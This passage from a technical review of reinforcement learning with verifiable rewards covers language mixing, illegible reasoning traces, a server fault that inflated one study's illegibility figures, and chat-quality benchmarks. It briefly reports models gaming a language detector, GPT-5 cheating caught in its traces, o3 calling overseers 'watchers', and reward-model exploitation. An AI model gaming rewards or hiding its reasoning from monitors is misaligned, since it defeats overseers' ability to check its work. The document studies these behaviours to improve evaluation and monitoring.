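Qwen and DeepSeek trained their models heavily on both English and Chinese, so a response can switch languages and still reach the right answer. A model trained on little Chinese would seldom sample a Chinese phrase and would rarely solve the problem when it did, so GRPO would have little language switching to reinforce.

The direction of the switches also suggests that English has a special role. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on 77.4% of Chinese prompts but almost never on English ones. Many of its switches were to an English technical term or a stock phrase such as "Final Answer". Some English terms also take fewer tokens. For example, "undefined" takes one, while either Chinese equivalent takes two.

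In other languages, a model may be more likely to switch to the language it reasons in best than to mix languages. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on Chinese or German problems had 0.0% consistency with the training language, but that figure could include both traces written entirely in another language and mixed ones. A consistency reward raised consistency to as much as 99.9%, but performance fell. SFT on Chinese traces kept consistency at 99.7%.

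*Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested deliberate mixing of English and Korean. A teacher model wrote traces in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. In most cases, models trained on these traces outperformed models trained on English-only or Korean-only traces. This supports the idea that mixing can help outside Chinese, but the researchers designed the mixture and taught it by imitation, so the result doesn't show that RLVR would produce it.

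### A detection procedure

A detector that assigns one language to a whole response will miss most mixing. If nine sentences of a trace are in English and one is in Chinese, it will probably label the trace English. Such a detector is also unsafe as a reward. *Think Natively* (2025) gives a reward of 0 when a language detector finds only the prompt's language in both the trace and the answer, and −1 otherwise. M-Thinker's training combined a consistency reward of this type with a judge's reward for matching an English trace. According to *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, the model learned to include just enough of the target language to pass the detector while relying on English and Chinese to reason.

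A more reliable check works on short segments:

1. Record the language that each prompt calls for. Leave out translation requests and prompts that ask for more than one language.
2. Separate the reasoning trace from the final answer.
3. Remove formulas, code and variable names. Mark names, quotations and established technical terms so that they do not count as switches.
4. Split the text into sentences, and each sentence into runs of a single script. For languages that share a script, such as English and German, apply a language identifier to each sentence and label very short fragments "unknown".
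5. Report the share of outputs with a switch, the number of switches per 1,000 tokens and the proportion of words in the wrong language. Give separate figures for the trace, the final answer and each prompt language.
6. Ask someone who reads both languages to check a sample of flagged and unflagged outputs.

The exclusions can change the result a lot. Li and colleagues removed formulas, function names, single letters and short strings of capitals, but they counted "Cauchy" in a Chinese sentence and a closing "Final Answer" as switches. The procedure above would therefore give QwQ-32B-Preview a lower figure than their 77.4%. Barzdukas and colleagues classified each trace by its first few letters or characters, which suited their experiment but would miss a switch halfway through.

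The manual check matters most when mixing is rare. Suppose 0.5% of outputs mix languages, and the detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags about 150, of which about 100 are false alarms. A rise in flagged outputs after RLVR could then be due only to the new checkpoint using more foreign names.

The prompts should cover several languages, because an English-only test would have found almost no mixing in QwQ-32B-Preview. They should also include stories, advice and conversation. The published counts come from mathematics, so they don't show how often RLVR causes mixing in open-ended text.

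### Useful code-switching or a defect

Bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation, which linguists call code-switching. Sullivan and Koller therefore leave open whether language mixing counts as language drift in the sense used in their theorems. Li and colleagues go further and call language mixing a "strategic reasoning behavior".

The frequency of mixing after training is poor evidence for that view, since GRPO also reinforces wording that merely accompanies correct answers. Experiments that intervene on language are more informative, but their results conflict. Restricting the model to Chinese reduced its performance on MATH-500 and improved it on Gaokao Cloze, while training for language consistency left DeepSeek's mathematics scores about the same. Li and colleagues mention another study that found mixing harmful in a smaller model on a single set of logic puzzles. Mixing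 probably helps when it lets a model use a language in which it reasons better about the problem, but many individual switches make no difference.

When a reasoning trace mixes languages, a developer has to weigh a possible small gain in accuracy against the needs of anyone who reads the trace to check the model's work. But the user has to understand the final answer, and none of the accuracy results show a benefit from mixing languages there. An unrequested switch in a story or a piece of advice is therefore a defect, even if the same model solves more problems when it mixes languages in its traces.

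## Checking for incoherent text and finding its cause

A reasoning trace can turn into text that makes no sense in any language. In the worst published examples, unrelated words, scraps of code and foreign characters appear every few words, yet the model often still gives a normal answer. An answer-matching verifier doesn't penalise this, so RLVR is an obvious possible cause. But faulty serving software, a high sampling temperature or imitation of another model's traces can produce similar text. Part of the best-known study of the problem seems to have measured a serving fault.

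### Jose's study of 14 models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, without the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six of Anthropic's Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

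GPT-4o graded each trace in chunks of about 5,000 characters, with higher scores for less legible text. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on a chemistry question, a chunk that scored 1 works through the problem in full sentences, and one that scored 3 is condensed but easy to follow. A chunk that scored 5 has a stray name in the middle of a chemical term ("the benz Sibelius would have lost the D"). In one that scored 8, the model reaches its answer between phrases such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". Jose considers text above 5 difficult to monitor.

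Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, but always returned to legible text for the final answer. Later parts of a trace were much more likely to be illegible than the beginning. A comment under the post *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026) gives mean scores of 4.59 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 4.30 for DeepSeek-R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the distilled models. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause.

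To find out whether models use the illegible text, Jose cut QwQ's traces at the first chunk that scored 6 or more and made the model answer immediately. It gave 36% more incorrect answers. But the cut also removed any sensible reasoning after that point, and it forced the model to answer from an unusual, unfinished trace. Repeating the test with 500-character chunks gave similar results but had the same problems. A better test would delete only the nonsense, retrain the model on the edited traces and compare its accuracy. One commenter was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by at most 3%. Jose expected a larger loss for models whose traces are as illegible as those of OpenAI's o3, but did not run the experiment.

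Jose also sampled 100 responses to each question from QwQ. The average correlation between a trace's legibility and the correctness of its answer was 0.061, so illegible traces led to correct answers about as often as legible ones. This is evidence against the idea that QwQ had developed a private code more efficient than English. It also suggests that further GRPO training would not make illegible text more or less common, because such text appears about equally often in correct and incorrect responses.

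### The rerun with another hosting provider

Jose accessed DeepSeek-R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host models, in his case Targon. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had used R1 extensively and found its traces fluent, so suspected a faulty server. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with the same grader and the same setting of 100 questions with three responses each, but sent the requests to another host, Novita.

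| DeepSeek-R1 | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.305 | 2.280 |
| Scores of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The post's summary reports a new mean of 2.30. No trace scored above 5, and in those that scored 5 the grader noted repetition and dense chemical notation, not gibberish. In Jose's paper, 29.4% of traces scored 7 or more. nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from the released data, but the lower figure of 20.3% is still far from zero. Both companies apparently ran the model with its weights rounded to 8-bit numbers, so rounding alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

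The accuracy figures suggest that the fault was Targon's. The 3.9-point rise in correct answers could be chance, but the 11.5-point fall in incorrect ones is about three standard errors if we treat the responses as independent. On the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible, nostalgebraist found that Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it selects questions on which Targon did unusually badly, and a second run on Targon might have done better on them too.

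Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that bad server configurations had contaminated his results. He said that the paper did not support some of its claims and that he should have compared the model's accuracy across providers before choosing one. He still thinks illegible text might help a model somewhat, even if legible reasoning would help it more.

The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that DeepSeek-R1 often writes illegible traces, or the contrast between R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The developers' own report of poor readability in DeepSeek-R1-Zero is unaffected, but Jose's score for that model might partly reflect the server. Jose believes the QwQ and Qwen3 results depend less on the provider, though he isn't confident of this. The mean of 3.3 for the distilled models is hard to interpret because R1 scored 2.3 even though its traces were readable throughout.

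*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. Its author, in a comment on Jose's post, describes giving QwQ complete traces and sampling new answers from them. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared after controlling for trace length.

### Graders and weak readers

An LLM judge that scores legibility may combine several qualities in one number. In *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, Jose found that different graders gave inconsistent scores, and that they might be marking traces down for Chinese words that made sense in context. He had also heard that his grader gave high scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. The grading prompt in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) combines English text, grammar, word choice,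 ease of understanding and suitable length in one score from 0 to 100. A trace could lose points under that prompt for being in correct German or for being too long.

Before relying on a grader, a developer should have it score ordinary technical text of the same kind as the traces. For chemistry traces, scoring worked solutions by chemists would show how many points the grader deducts for notation alone. Counting repeated lines separately from characters in unexpected scripts makes it easier to see what changed after RLVR. For a fault as obvious as the one on Targon, reading 20 traces is quicker than calibrating a grader.

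A weak-reader test measures a trace's legibility by whether a less capable model can use it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave weak models incomplete traces and measured how well the models could finish the tasks, which it calls transfer utility. Across 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models, those from the most accurate and the most efficient models had the lowest transfer utility. Sullivan and Koller's experiment with shortened traces used a similar idea.

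A strong model's trace can be correct and free of strange language but still have low transfer utility, because it leaves out steps that a weak model needs. A trace can also contain nonsense and still be easy to use if it includes all the working. The test is therefore better at finding missing reasoning than stray words. Roytburg and colleagues found that transfer utility helped predict whether a weak model could verify mathematical or logical reasoning, but was less helpful for reasoning that depended mainly on facts.

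### Training settings that produce nonsense

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* tried to produce illegible reasoning. The researchers trained two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics with GRPO while varying the temperature, the KL coefficient and the length reward.

Temperature had the clearest effect. On GSM8K, the researchers trained at a temperature of 1.5 with a small extra reward for unpredictable text. In several runs, accuracy held steady or rose while the traces filled with code fragments and foreign characters. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the extra reward left little or no nonsense. But on a larger dataset of about 64,000 problems, training at 1.5 produced nonsense even without the extra reward, and the trained model still wrote some when sampled at a temperature of 1.

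A modest rise in sampling temperature can greatly increase the share of unsuitable tokens. Suppose that 100,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in a billion, and that one suitable token has almost all the rest. At a temperature of 1, the unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 0.01%, or about one per 10,000-token trace. At 1.5, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/1.5 before rescaling, which turns one in a billion into one in a million. The unsuitable tokens then make up about 9% of the output, and GRPO reinforces those that end up in correct responses.

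The nonsense did not seem to contribute to the reasoning. In one example, fragments such as "FFFFFF" replace the openings of sentences, but the model still adds 4 walnut trees to 6 correctly, and the complete calculation is readable. Several words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random seeds, which suggests that the starting model made some stray tokens easier to pick up than others.

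In the KL experiments, the researchers also tried negative coefficients, which reward departures from the starting model. Models trained this way often solved the problem legibly and then repeated punctuation or the boxed answer hundreds of times. The repetition was an easy way to move away from the starting model without losing the reward for accuracy. At a temperature of 0.3, these models often remained fully legible.

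Length budgets shortened the model's reasoning but did not turn it into a compressed code. After about 30,000 examples with a budget of 50 tokens, the 7B model mostly stopped calculating and wrote filler of exactly the right length before guessing. Lowering the budget gradually shortened responses to about 180 tokens and left them generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

A commenter reports the opposite problem from training Qwen3-4B to forecast prediction markets. The model's traces had been getting shorter, so the commenter penalised lengths outside a target range. A target of about 600 tokens gave normal traces, about 1,000 gave strange ones and about 1,600 gave gibberish. Higher temperatures made the problem worse. The logs are lost, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a minimum length is riskier than a maximum when the model has nothing useful to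 add.

The experiments show that reinforcement learning on checked answers can teach a small model to write nonsense under unusual settings. The verifier may not be essential to this effect, since any reward that doesn't score the trace would also allow it.

### Garbled traces in commercial models

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known commercial example. A published o3 trace contains "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* cite a paper in which o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text, so such words were not limited to a few samples.

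One person who worked on the research that published these traces attributes most of the repetition to supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI applied it directly to the reasoning traces during safety training, after the reinforcement learning that taught o3 to solve problems. Traces from before the safety stage contain new terms and words with shifted meanings, but not the extreme repetition. On this account, RLVR is the suspected cause of the changed vocabulary but not of the repetition. Outsiders can read some of the earlier traces, but they can't run the checkpoints to test the explanation.

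nostalgebraist doubts that RLVR normally leads to traces like o3's. Reasoning models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Qwen and other developers write much more ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. The other participant replies that their developers may have trained the traces to be readable. Both points are fair, and the disagreement is hard to resolve because developers seldom publish how they trained their traces. o3 shows that a successful model can have very strange traces, but not how often RLVR produces them without other interventions.

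Sullivan and Koller reproduce a similar fragment from GPT-5 that the evaluation organisation METR found. It includes the line "Ear illusions" among stray quotation marks, just before the model introduces its final code steps. In its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found "limited evidence" that this kind of language had become less common. A participant in the debate thought the published excerpts from both models looked much like o3's. Others suggested that OpenAI had trained later models on o3's traces, in which case the models could have learned the odd words from them.

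Developers' statements from 2026 are mixed. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, as quoted in the debate, the evaluator Apollo found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the sentence's meaning, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. The participant who worked on o3's traces says newer GPT-5 models write traces much closer to ordinary assistant prose, and suspects OpenAI trained them to do so.

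According to nostalgebraist's report of Anthropic's position, Anthropic rewarded traces directly during reinforcement learning for models before Claude 4.5. It did not deliberately do this for later models, but it first trained them to imitate traces from the earlier ones, and in several recent models some traces reached the reward model by accident. The legible Claude traces in Jose's study are therefore little evidence of what RLVR does when the reward does not depend on the trace.

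### Why a readable trace can still mislead

A trace is legible if a reader can follow it and monitorable if an observer can use it to work out what the model is doing and why. A model might guess an answer and then write a tidy derivation of it. The trace would be legible, but a monitor that trusted it would be wrong about how the model got the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written rationales can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model.

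Traces with odd language can still be informative. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, even though some of the traces were oddly worded. In o3's traces, "watchers" seems to refer to human overseers. A monitor given this meaning could flag a passage that otherwise looked like nonsense, but a monitor reading a single trace would probably miss it.

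RLVR may improve monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested earlier reports that monitorability rises in the first part of a run, and found that the gains depended heavily on the training data. Varied data and instruction-following prompts were critical, and models with better reasoning scores did not necessarily produce more transparent traces. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to more concentrated responses and greater attention to the prompt. They found less evidence that the models relied more on their written reasoning, so a trace may become more informative without becoming a more faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

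A developer should not assume that a higher legibility score makes a trace a better safety check. Jose warns that training traces to be readable could make them look good without changing the reasoning behind them. To test monitorability, a developer can plant something for the monitor to find, such as a hint that gives away the answer, and count how often the trace mentions the hint when the model uses it.

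### Incoherent final answers

A model can write a garbled trace and a clear answer, as nearly all of Jose's examples show. When the answer itself is hard to read, it helps to distinguish odd style, corrupted text and the collapse of a whole training run.

Complaints about style grew in 2026. Sullivan and Koller describe users building "Claudish-to-English" translators for Claude's prose. One example turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". The original is grammatical and understandable, but a reader has to know what "gated" and "land" mean in software development. Other users instruct models to write in Simplified Technical English, a controlled form of the language for technical manuals. RLVR is a suspected cause because coding agents train heavily on checked tasks, but their answers may also have picked up the style from programmers' notes, imitated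 traces or rewards for brevity. Sullivan and Koller's experiment used small models and measured traces, so it doesn't show where Claude's style came from.

Stray tokens are a different fault. nostalgebraist had seen badly configured DeepSeek-R1 servers produce unrelated words in answers as well as in traces. During the rerun, another provider, Azure, often returned empty answers, apparently because the model used up its token limit while still reasoning. Neither fault requires any change in the weights, but training did change them in the high-temperature experiments. The walnut-tree answer begins one sentence with "Interr there are currently 4 walnut trees" and labels its result "absl answer", yet an answer-matching verifier would still accept the boxed 10.

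A preference-trained reward model that reads the answer would probably penalise such fragments, but it can reward other kinds of nonsense. Sullivan and Koller cite 2022 work by Korbak and colleagues in which models trained on a sentiment classifier's score could learn to repeat a single token.

A whole run can also collapse into gibberish because of its software. Developers usually sample responses with a fast inference program and compute the updates with a separate training program. The two programs load the same weights, but differences in rounding and implementation can give a token slightly different probabilities. Let $\mu(k)$ be the probability of token $k$ in the sampling program, $\pi(k)$ its probability in the training program, and $\bar{A}_k$ the average advantage of responses that use it at a given position. If advantages average zero, the expected push on the token's score before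 the softmax is

$$\mu(k)\,\bar{A}_k \quad \text{instead of} \quad \pi(k)\,\bar{A}_k$$

If the sampler draws a stray token 1% of the time but the trainer gives it a probability of 0.1%, the update for that token is ten times as strong as it should be. If the token usually appears in wrong answers, training lowers its probability. But if the sampler keeps producing it, the downward updates continue and can disturb other text through the shared parameters. Small gaps also accumulate over long responses. An average difference of 0.001 in the log-probability of each token adds up to 10 over 10,000 tokens, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole response would differ by a factor of about 22,000.

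This problem doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so PPO with a preference-trained reward model can have it too. DPO avoids it by not sampling responses during training. The problem may show up more often in RLVR runs because long reasoning traces give small gaps more room to accumulate.

### An order for finding the cause

The easiest checks come first. Someone who uses a closed model through a single provider can usually do only the second check, so they can often only suspect the cause.

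1. **Repeat the prompts on a second provider.** Keep the temperature and token limit the same, and compare accuracy as well as legibility. A gross fault needs few prompts: if 20% of traces were garbled on both providers, 20 clean ones in a row would have only a 1.2% chance. A developer with the weights can use a different inference program instead. If the fault disappears and accuracy improves, the first server is the likely cause.
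2. **Lower the temperature.** Going from 1.0 to 0.6 removes most very unlikely tokens. Avoid zero, because always taking the most likely token can cause repetition of its own. If the nonsense disappears, it came from improbable tokens, but RLVR may still have made those tokens more probable than they were before.
3. **Test the checkpoint from immediately before RLVR.** Use the same server and settings. Count faults per 1,000 tokens and compare passages at similar positions, because traces tend to get worse as they go on and the later checkpoint may write longer ones. If both checkpoints have the fault at similar rates, it predates RLVR. If only the later one has it, something in that stage caused it, though not necessarily the verifier.
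4. **Inspect the training logs.** Read saved responses from successive steps to find where the fault began, then check the temperature, the KL coefficient, any length reward and the token probabilities from both programs. If the two sets of probabilities drift apart just before the text breaks down, suspect the software. If particular odd words become more common over many steps and appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones, the reward is probably reinforcing them.

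## Judging the quality of chat, writing and general answers

An answer can be coherent and in the right language throughout and still be dull or unhelpful. Researchers mostly use LLM judges to assess how interesting and helpful answers are. In the best-matched experiment so far, RLVR on mathematics hardly changed a model's chat scores, while training on chat with a preference reward raised them a great deal. It is less certain how much of that rise human readers would notice.

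### How open-ended answers get a score

In a pairwise test, a judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. Some benchmarks also give the judge a rubric to apply, and others ask for a mark out of 100 without any comparison. Bhaskar and colleagues used benchmarks of all these types:

| Benchmark | Requests | What the LLM judge does | Score |
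|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Chooses between the model's answer and one from GPT-4 | Win rate, 0 to 100 |
| WildBench | 1,024 | Compares the answer with one from GPT-4, using a rubric for that request | −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better) |
| Creative Writing v3 | 96 story chapters | Marks each chapter | 0 to 100 |

LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41, and its extra length accounts for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. The correction doesn't cover other features that can sway a judge, such as bullet points. Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first, so careful evaluators show them each pair in both orders.

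Human raters are slow and expensive, so their samples are usually small. Bhaskar and colleagues ranked answers to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them. On 62% of the prompts, their model that reasons before answering beat a matched model that answers directly. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time.

### Mathematics-trained models on chat and stories

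Bhaskar and colleagues also tested four public reasoning models whose developers had concentrated on mathematics and similar tasks. Here they are beside the ordinary chat models of the same families:

| Model | Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary chat model | −7.0 | 32.1 | 55.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's data | −10.2 | 23.8 | 60.0 |
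| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary chat model | 22.2 | 37.1 | 49.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's data | −29.8 | 16.2 | 40.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 15.8 | 47.7 | 68.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | RLVR on the base model | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |

All four reasoning models scored below their ordinary counterparts on WildBench, and Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that skills from RLVR do not generalise to open-ended tasks. But three of the four scored higher on creative writing. Only SimpleRL-Zoo was itself trained with RLVR, while the other three learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The models also differ in their SFT data, and the ordinary chat models had far more training on conversation, which could explain the WildBench gap even if verifiable rewards did no harm.

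It is fairer to compare SimpleRL-Zoo with its base model before RLVR. With a simple chat template, that model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored −65.8 on WildBench and 39.1 on creative writing, so RLVR greatly improved both scores. Part of this gain probably comes from learning to answer the request and then stop, which base models often fail to do. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the same base model on chat, using a preference-trained reward model to score the final answers. Their version scored 22.2 on WildBench but only 54.0 on creative writing, where it was less than a point above SimpleRL-Zoo. The two projects used different prompts and settings, so the similarity in creative writing scores is only suggestive.

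In an appendix experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues removed the difference in SFT data by starting every run from the same SFT checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers. They trained it for 120 steps on mathematics, on chat or on an equal mixture of the two. The reward came from answer checking for mathematics and from a reward model for chat.

| | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
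|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| After mathematics | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| After chat | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| After the mixture | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

Training on mathematics changed the chat scores by about a point or less, which is within the noise that Ettinger and colleagues measured for AlpacaEval. A second checkpoint, which answers without a reasoning trace, lost 1.5 points on AlpacaEval and gained 3.2 on WildBench. So RLVR had little effect on chat quality in these runs. The mixture kept most of the gains in mathematics and on WildBench.

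The runs were short, though, and mathematics accuracy rose by only 5.9 points, so there was little improvement to carry over to chat. Longer training could have a different effect, as it did for Olmo 3.1 Think, whose AlpacaEval score fell. The mathematics and chat runs also differed in prompts and reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prompts or the reward produced the gain in chat.

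### Chat scores across DeepSeek-R1's stages

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for R1-Zero, three intermediate checkpoints (Dev1 to Dev3) and the final model. ArenaHard, in the last column, is another set of user requests scored by an LLM judge.

| Checkpoint | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR on the base model | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT of the base model on thousands of conversational reasoning examples | 50.1 | 77.0 |
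| Dev2 | Dev1, then reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | A second round of SFT, with writing and other general examples added | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Dev3, then reinforcement learning with rule-based and preference rewards | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The table has no score for the base model, so R1-Zero's low scores don't show that RLVR harmed its chat. The step from Dev1 to Dev2 comes closest to isolating verifiable rewards, although it also included the language-consistency reward. In that step, the AlpacaEval score rose by 5.7 points and the ArenaHard score fell by 3.8. DeepSeek describes this stage's effect on preference benchmarks as limited, which fits the small changes in the Llama experiment.

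R1's training used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. That stage raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7. Preference rewards explain only part of the difference between R1-Zero and R1, because 37.4 of the 62.9 points that separate them on AlpacaEval had been gained by Dev3, before any preference reward was used. Most of those 37.4 points come from the conversational SFT examples that R1-Zero never had. The second round of SFT, which used about 800,000 examples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), contributed 6.3 of them.

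Even the 25.5-point gain in the final stage has more than one possible cause. The first 1,300 steps used other rewards, and the last 400 introduced both preference rewards and general instructions as training prompts. Preference training on general prompts probably produced most of the gain, since the earlier rule-based stage had changed the AlpacaEval score by only 5.7 points. A score from step 1,300 would show how much of the gain came from the last 400 steps. The developers kept the preference phase short because they found that more steps could lead the model to exploit the reward model.

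### Whether better reasoning makes a better general answer

Chat scores measure the whole output, so they can't show whether the reasoning trace helped. Li, Pang and Yu (2026), in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, separated the two with a method they call cross-generation. One model writes a trace, and a second model receives it and writes only the final answer. If the trace matters most, a weak model should do well with a strong model's trace. They tried this with Qwen3 models of different sizes on 200 of the hardest MATH problems and on AlpacaEval:

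| Trace from | Answer from | MATH accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.7B | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| 8B | 1.7B | 82.5% | 56.6% |
| 1.7B | 8B | 66.0% | 61.2% |
| 8B | 8B | 83.5% | 67.7% |

In mathematics, nearly all of the difference came from the reasoning trace, perhaps because a good trace already contains the answer and the second model only has to copy it. On the general requests in AlpacaEval, a better trace raised the win rate by 6.5 to 10.6 points, while using a better model to write the answer raised it by 11.1 to 15.2 points.

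The paper's title claims more than this, but the models in the table differ in size, and the comparison has no checkpoints from before and after RLVR. A direct test would be to train a model on mathematics, give its traces from before and after training to the same answering model, and compare the answers to general questions.

Li, Pang and Yu trained models on general questions with a reward model, then swapped reasoning traces and answers between the old and new versions. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists, training raised the average reward of Qwen3-1.7B from 0.1842 to 0.2182. Pairing the new traces with the old model's answers raised the original reward by only 0.0007, while pairing the old traces with the new model's answers raised it by 0.0306. Training had improved the answers but left the reasoning about as useful as before. In two other small models, the new traces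 helped more, but still less than the new answers.

They explain this by a loose link between trace and answer. To measure it, they sampled eight traces per question and eight answers per trace. On MATH, answers from the same trace nearly always agreed on whether they were right or wrong. On ExpertQA, they divided the spread between the traces' average scores by the spread of scores within a trace, and the ratio for Qwen3-1.7B was typically about 0.65. Some of that is chance, because an average of eight scores varies even if every trace is equally good. Removing this part gives

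$$\sqrt{0.65^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}} \approx 0.55$$

which means that the choice of trace accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation in scores. A reward on the final answer is then a weak signal about the reasoning.

The paper's evidence for a contrast with mathematics is less clear. Training Qwen3-1.7B on MATH raised accuracy by 9.20 points. Combining the trained model's traces with the original model's answers raised it by 7.60 points, which the paper presents as most of the gain, but combining the original model's traces with the trained model's answers raised it by 7.45. Traces were limited to 2,047 tokens, so the answering model may have had to finish some of the calculations itself.

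The proposed fix, START (Separated Thinking And Response Training), has two phases. In the first, the reward still depends on the final answer, but the update uses only the trace's tokens. The second trains on both the trace and the answer as usual. After the first phase, having the old model answer from the new traces raised its reward by 0.0046, compared with 0.0007 under ordinary GRPO. The finished model beat the GRPO model in 59% of comparisons, although its average reward was only slightly higher, at 0.2201.

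START's first phase is also an unusually direct example of training that changes text outside its target. Li, Pang and Yu write that the model cannot raise its reward by adjusting its answers in this phase, because the update skips the answer tokens. Yet the new model's answers to old traces gained 0.0055, more than the new traces did. Training the reasoning also changed how the model wrote its answers, because both depend on the same parameters.

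Other work reports that gains from RLVR do carry over. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) lists studies in which training on mathematics and code improved general reasoning and tasks that require tool use, and others in which training on games and puzzles improved scores on reasoning benchmarks. Most of these tasks still have checkable results, and transfer is not assured even there. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models on science questions, coding, planning and instruction following, and found that most of the models that did well in mathematics did not transfer those gains to other domains. For open-ended answers, the most favourable evidence is SimpleRL-Zoo's large gain over its base model, but the models that could already converse before RLVR showed no comparable improvement.

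### How well judges track preferences in writing

All of these results depend on judges that may not share readers' taste. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by language models, in genres from poetry to product manuals. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators then scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least a point.

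Reward models that output a score directly, the usual type in RLHF, picked the annotators' choice 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%, and guessing would give 50%. The three reward models that write out their reasoning first averaged 64.6% across English and Chinese. The abstract's figure for this type, 81.8%, is the best model's English score. Reasoning didn't reliably help the general-purpose LLM judges. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on 48.1% of the English pairs and 42.0% of the Chinese ones.

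A score of 42% on 600 pairs is too low to come from guessing, which suggests that o3 has consistent preferences that differ from the annotators'. Part of the disagreement may come from the annotators' guidelines, under which a subheading on every paragraph is a sign of formulaic writing. A judge might count the same subheadings as good organisation, and ordinary readers could agree with either view.

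The benchmark also has weaknesses. The preferred English texts vary about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so the pairs are only loosely matched. Two of the reward models have the same English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Ying and colleagues also emphasise how much scores vary between genres, but one of their examples, a model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, is only 2 correct choices out of 11. The low average scores are based on many more pairs. The texts are also longer than most chat answers, with a median of about 2,179 tokens in the 263 pairs that *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses.

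An inaccurate judge can hide a real difference between two checkpoints. If readers would prefer the later checkpoint with probability $w$, and the judge agrees with readers with probability $a$ whichever checkpoint wrote the better text, the measured win rate is

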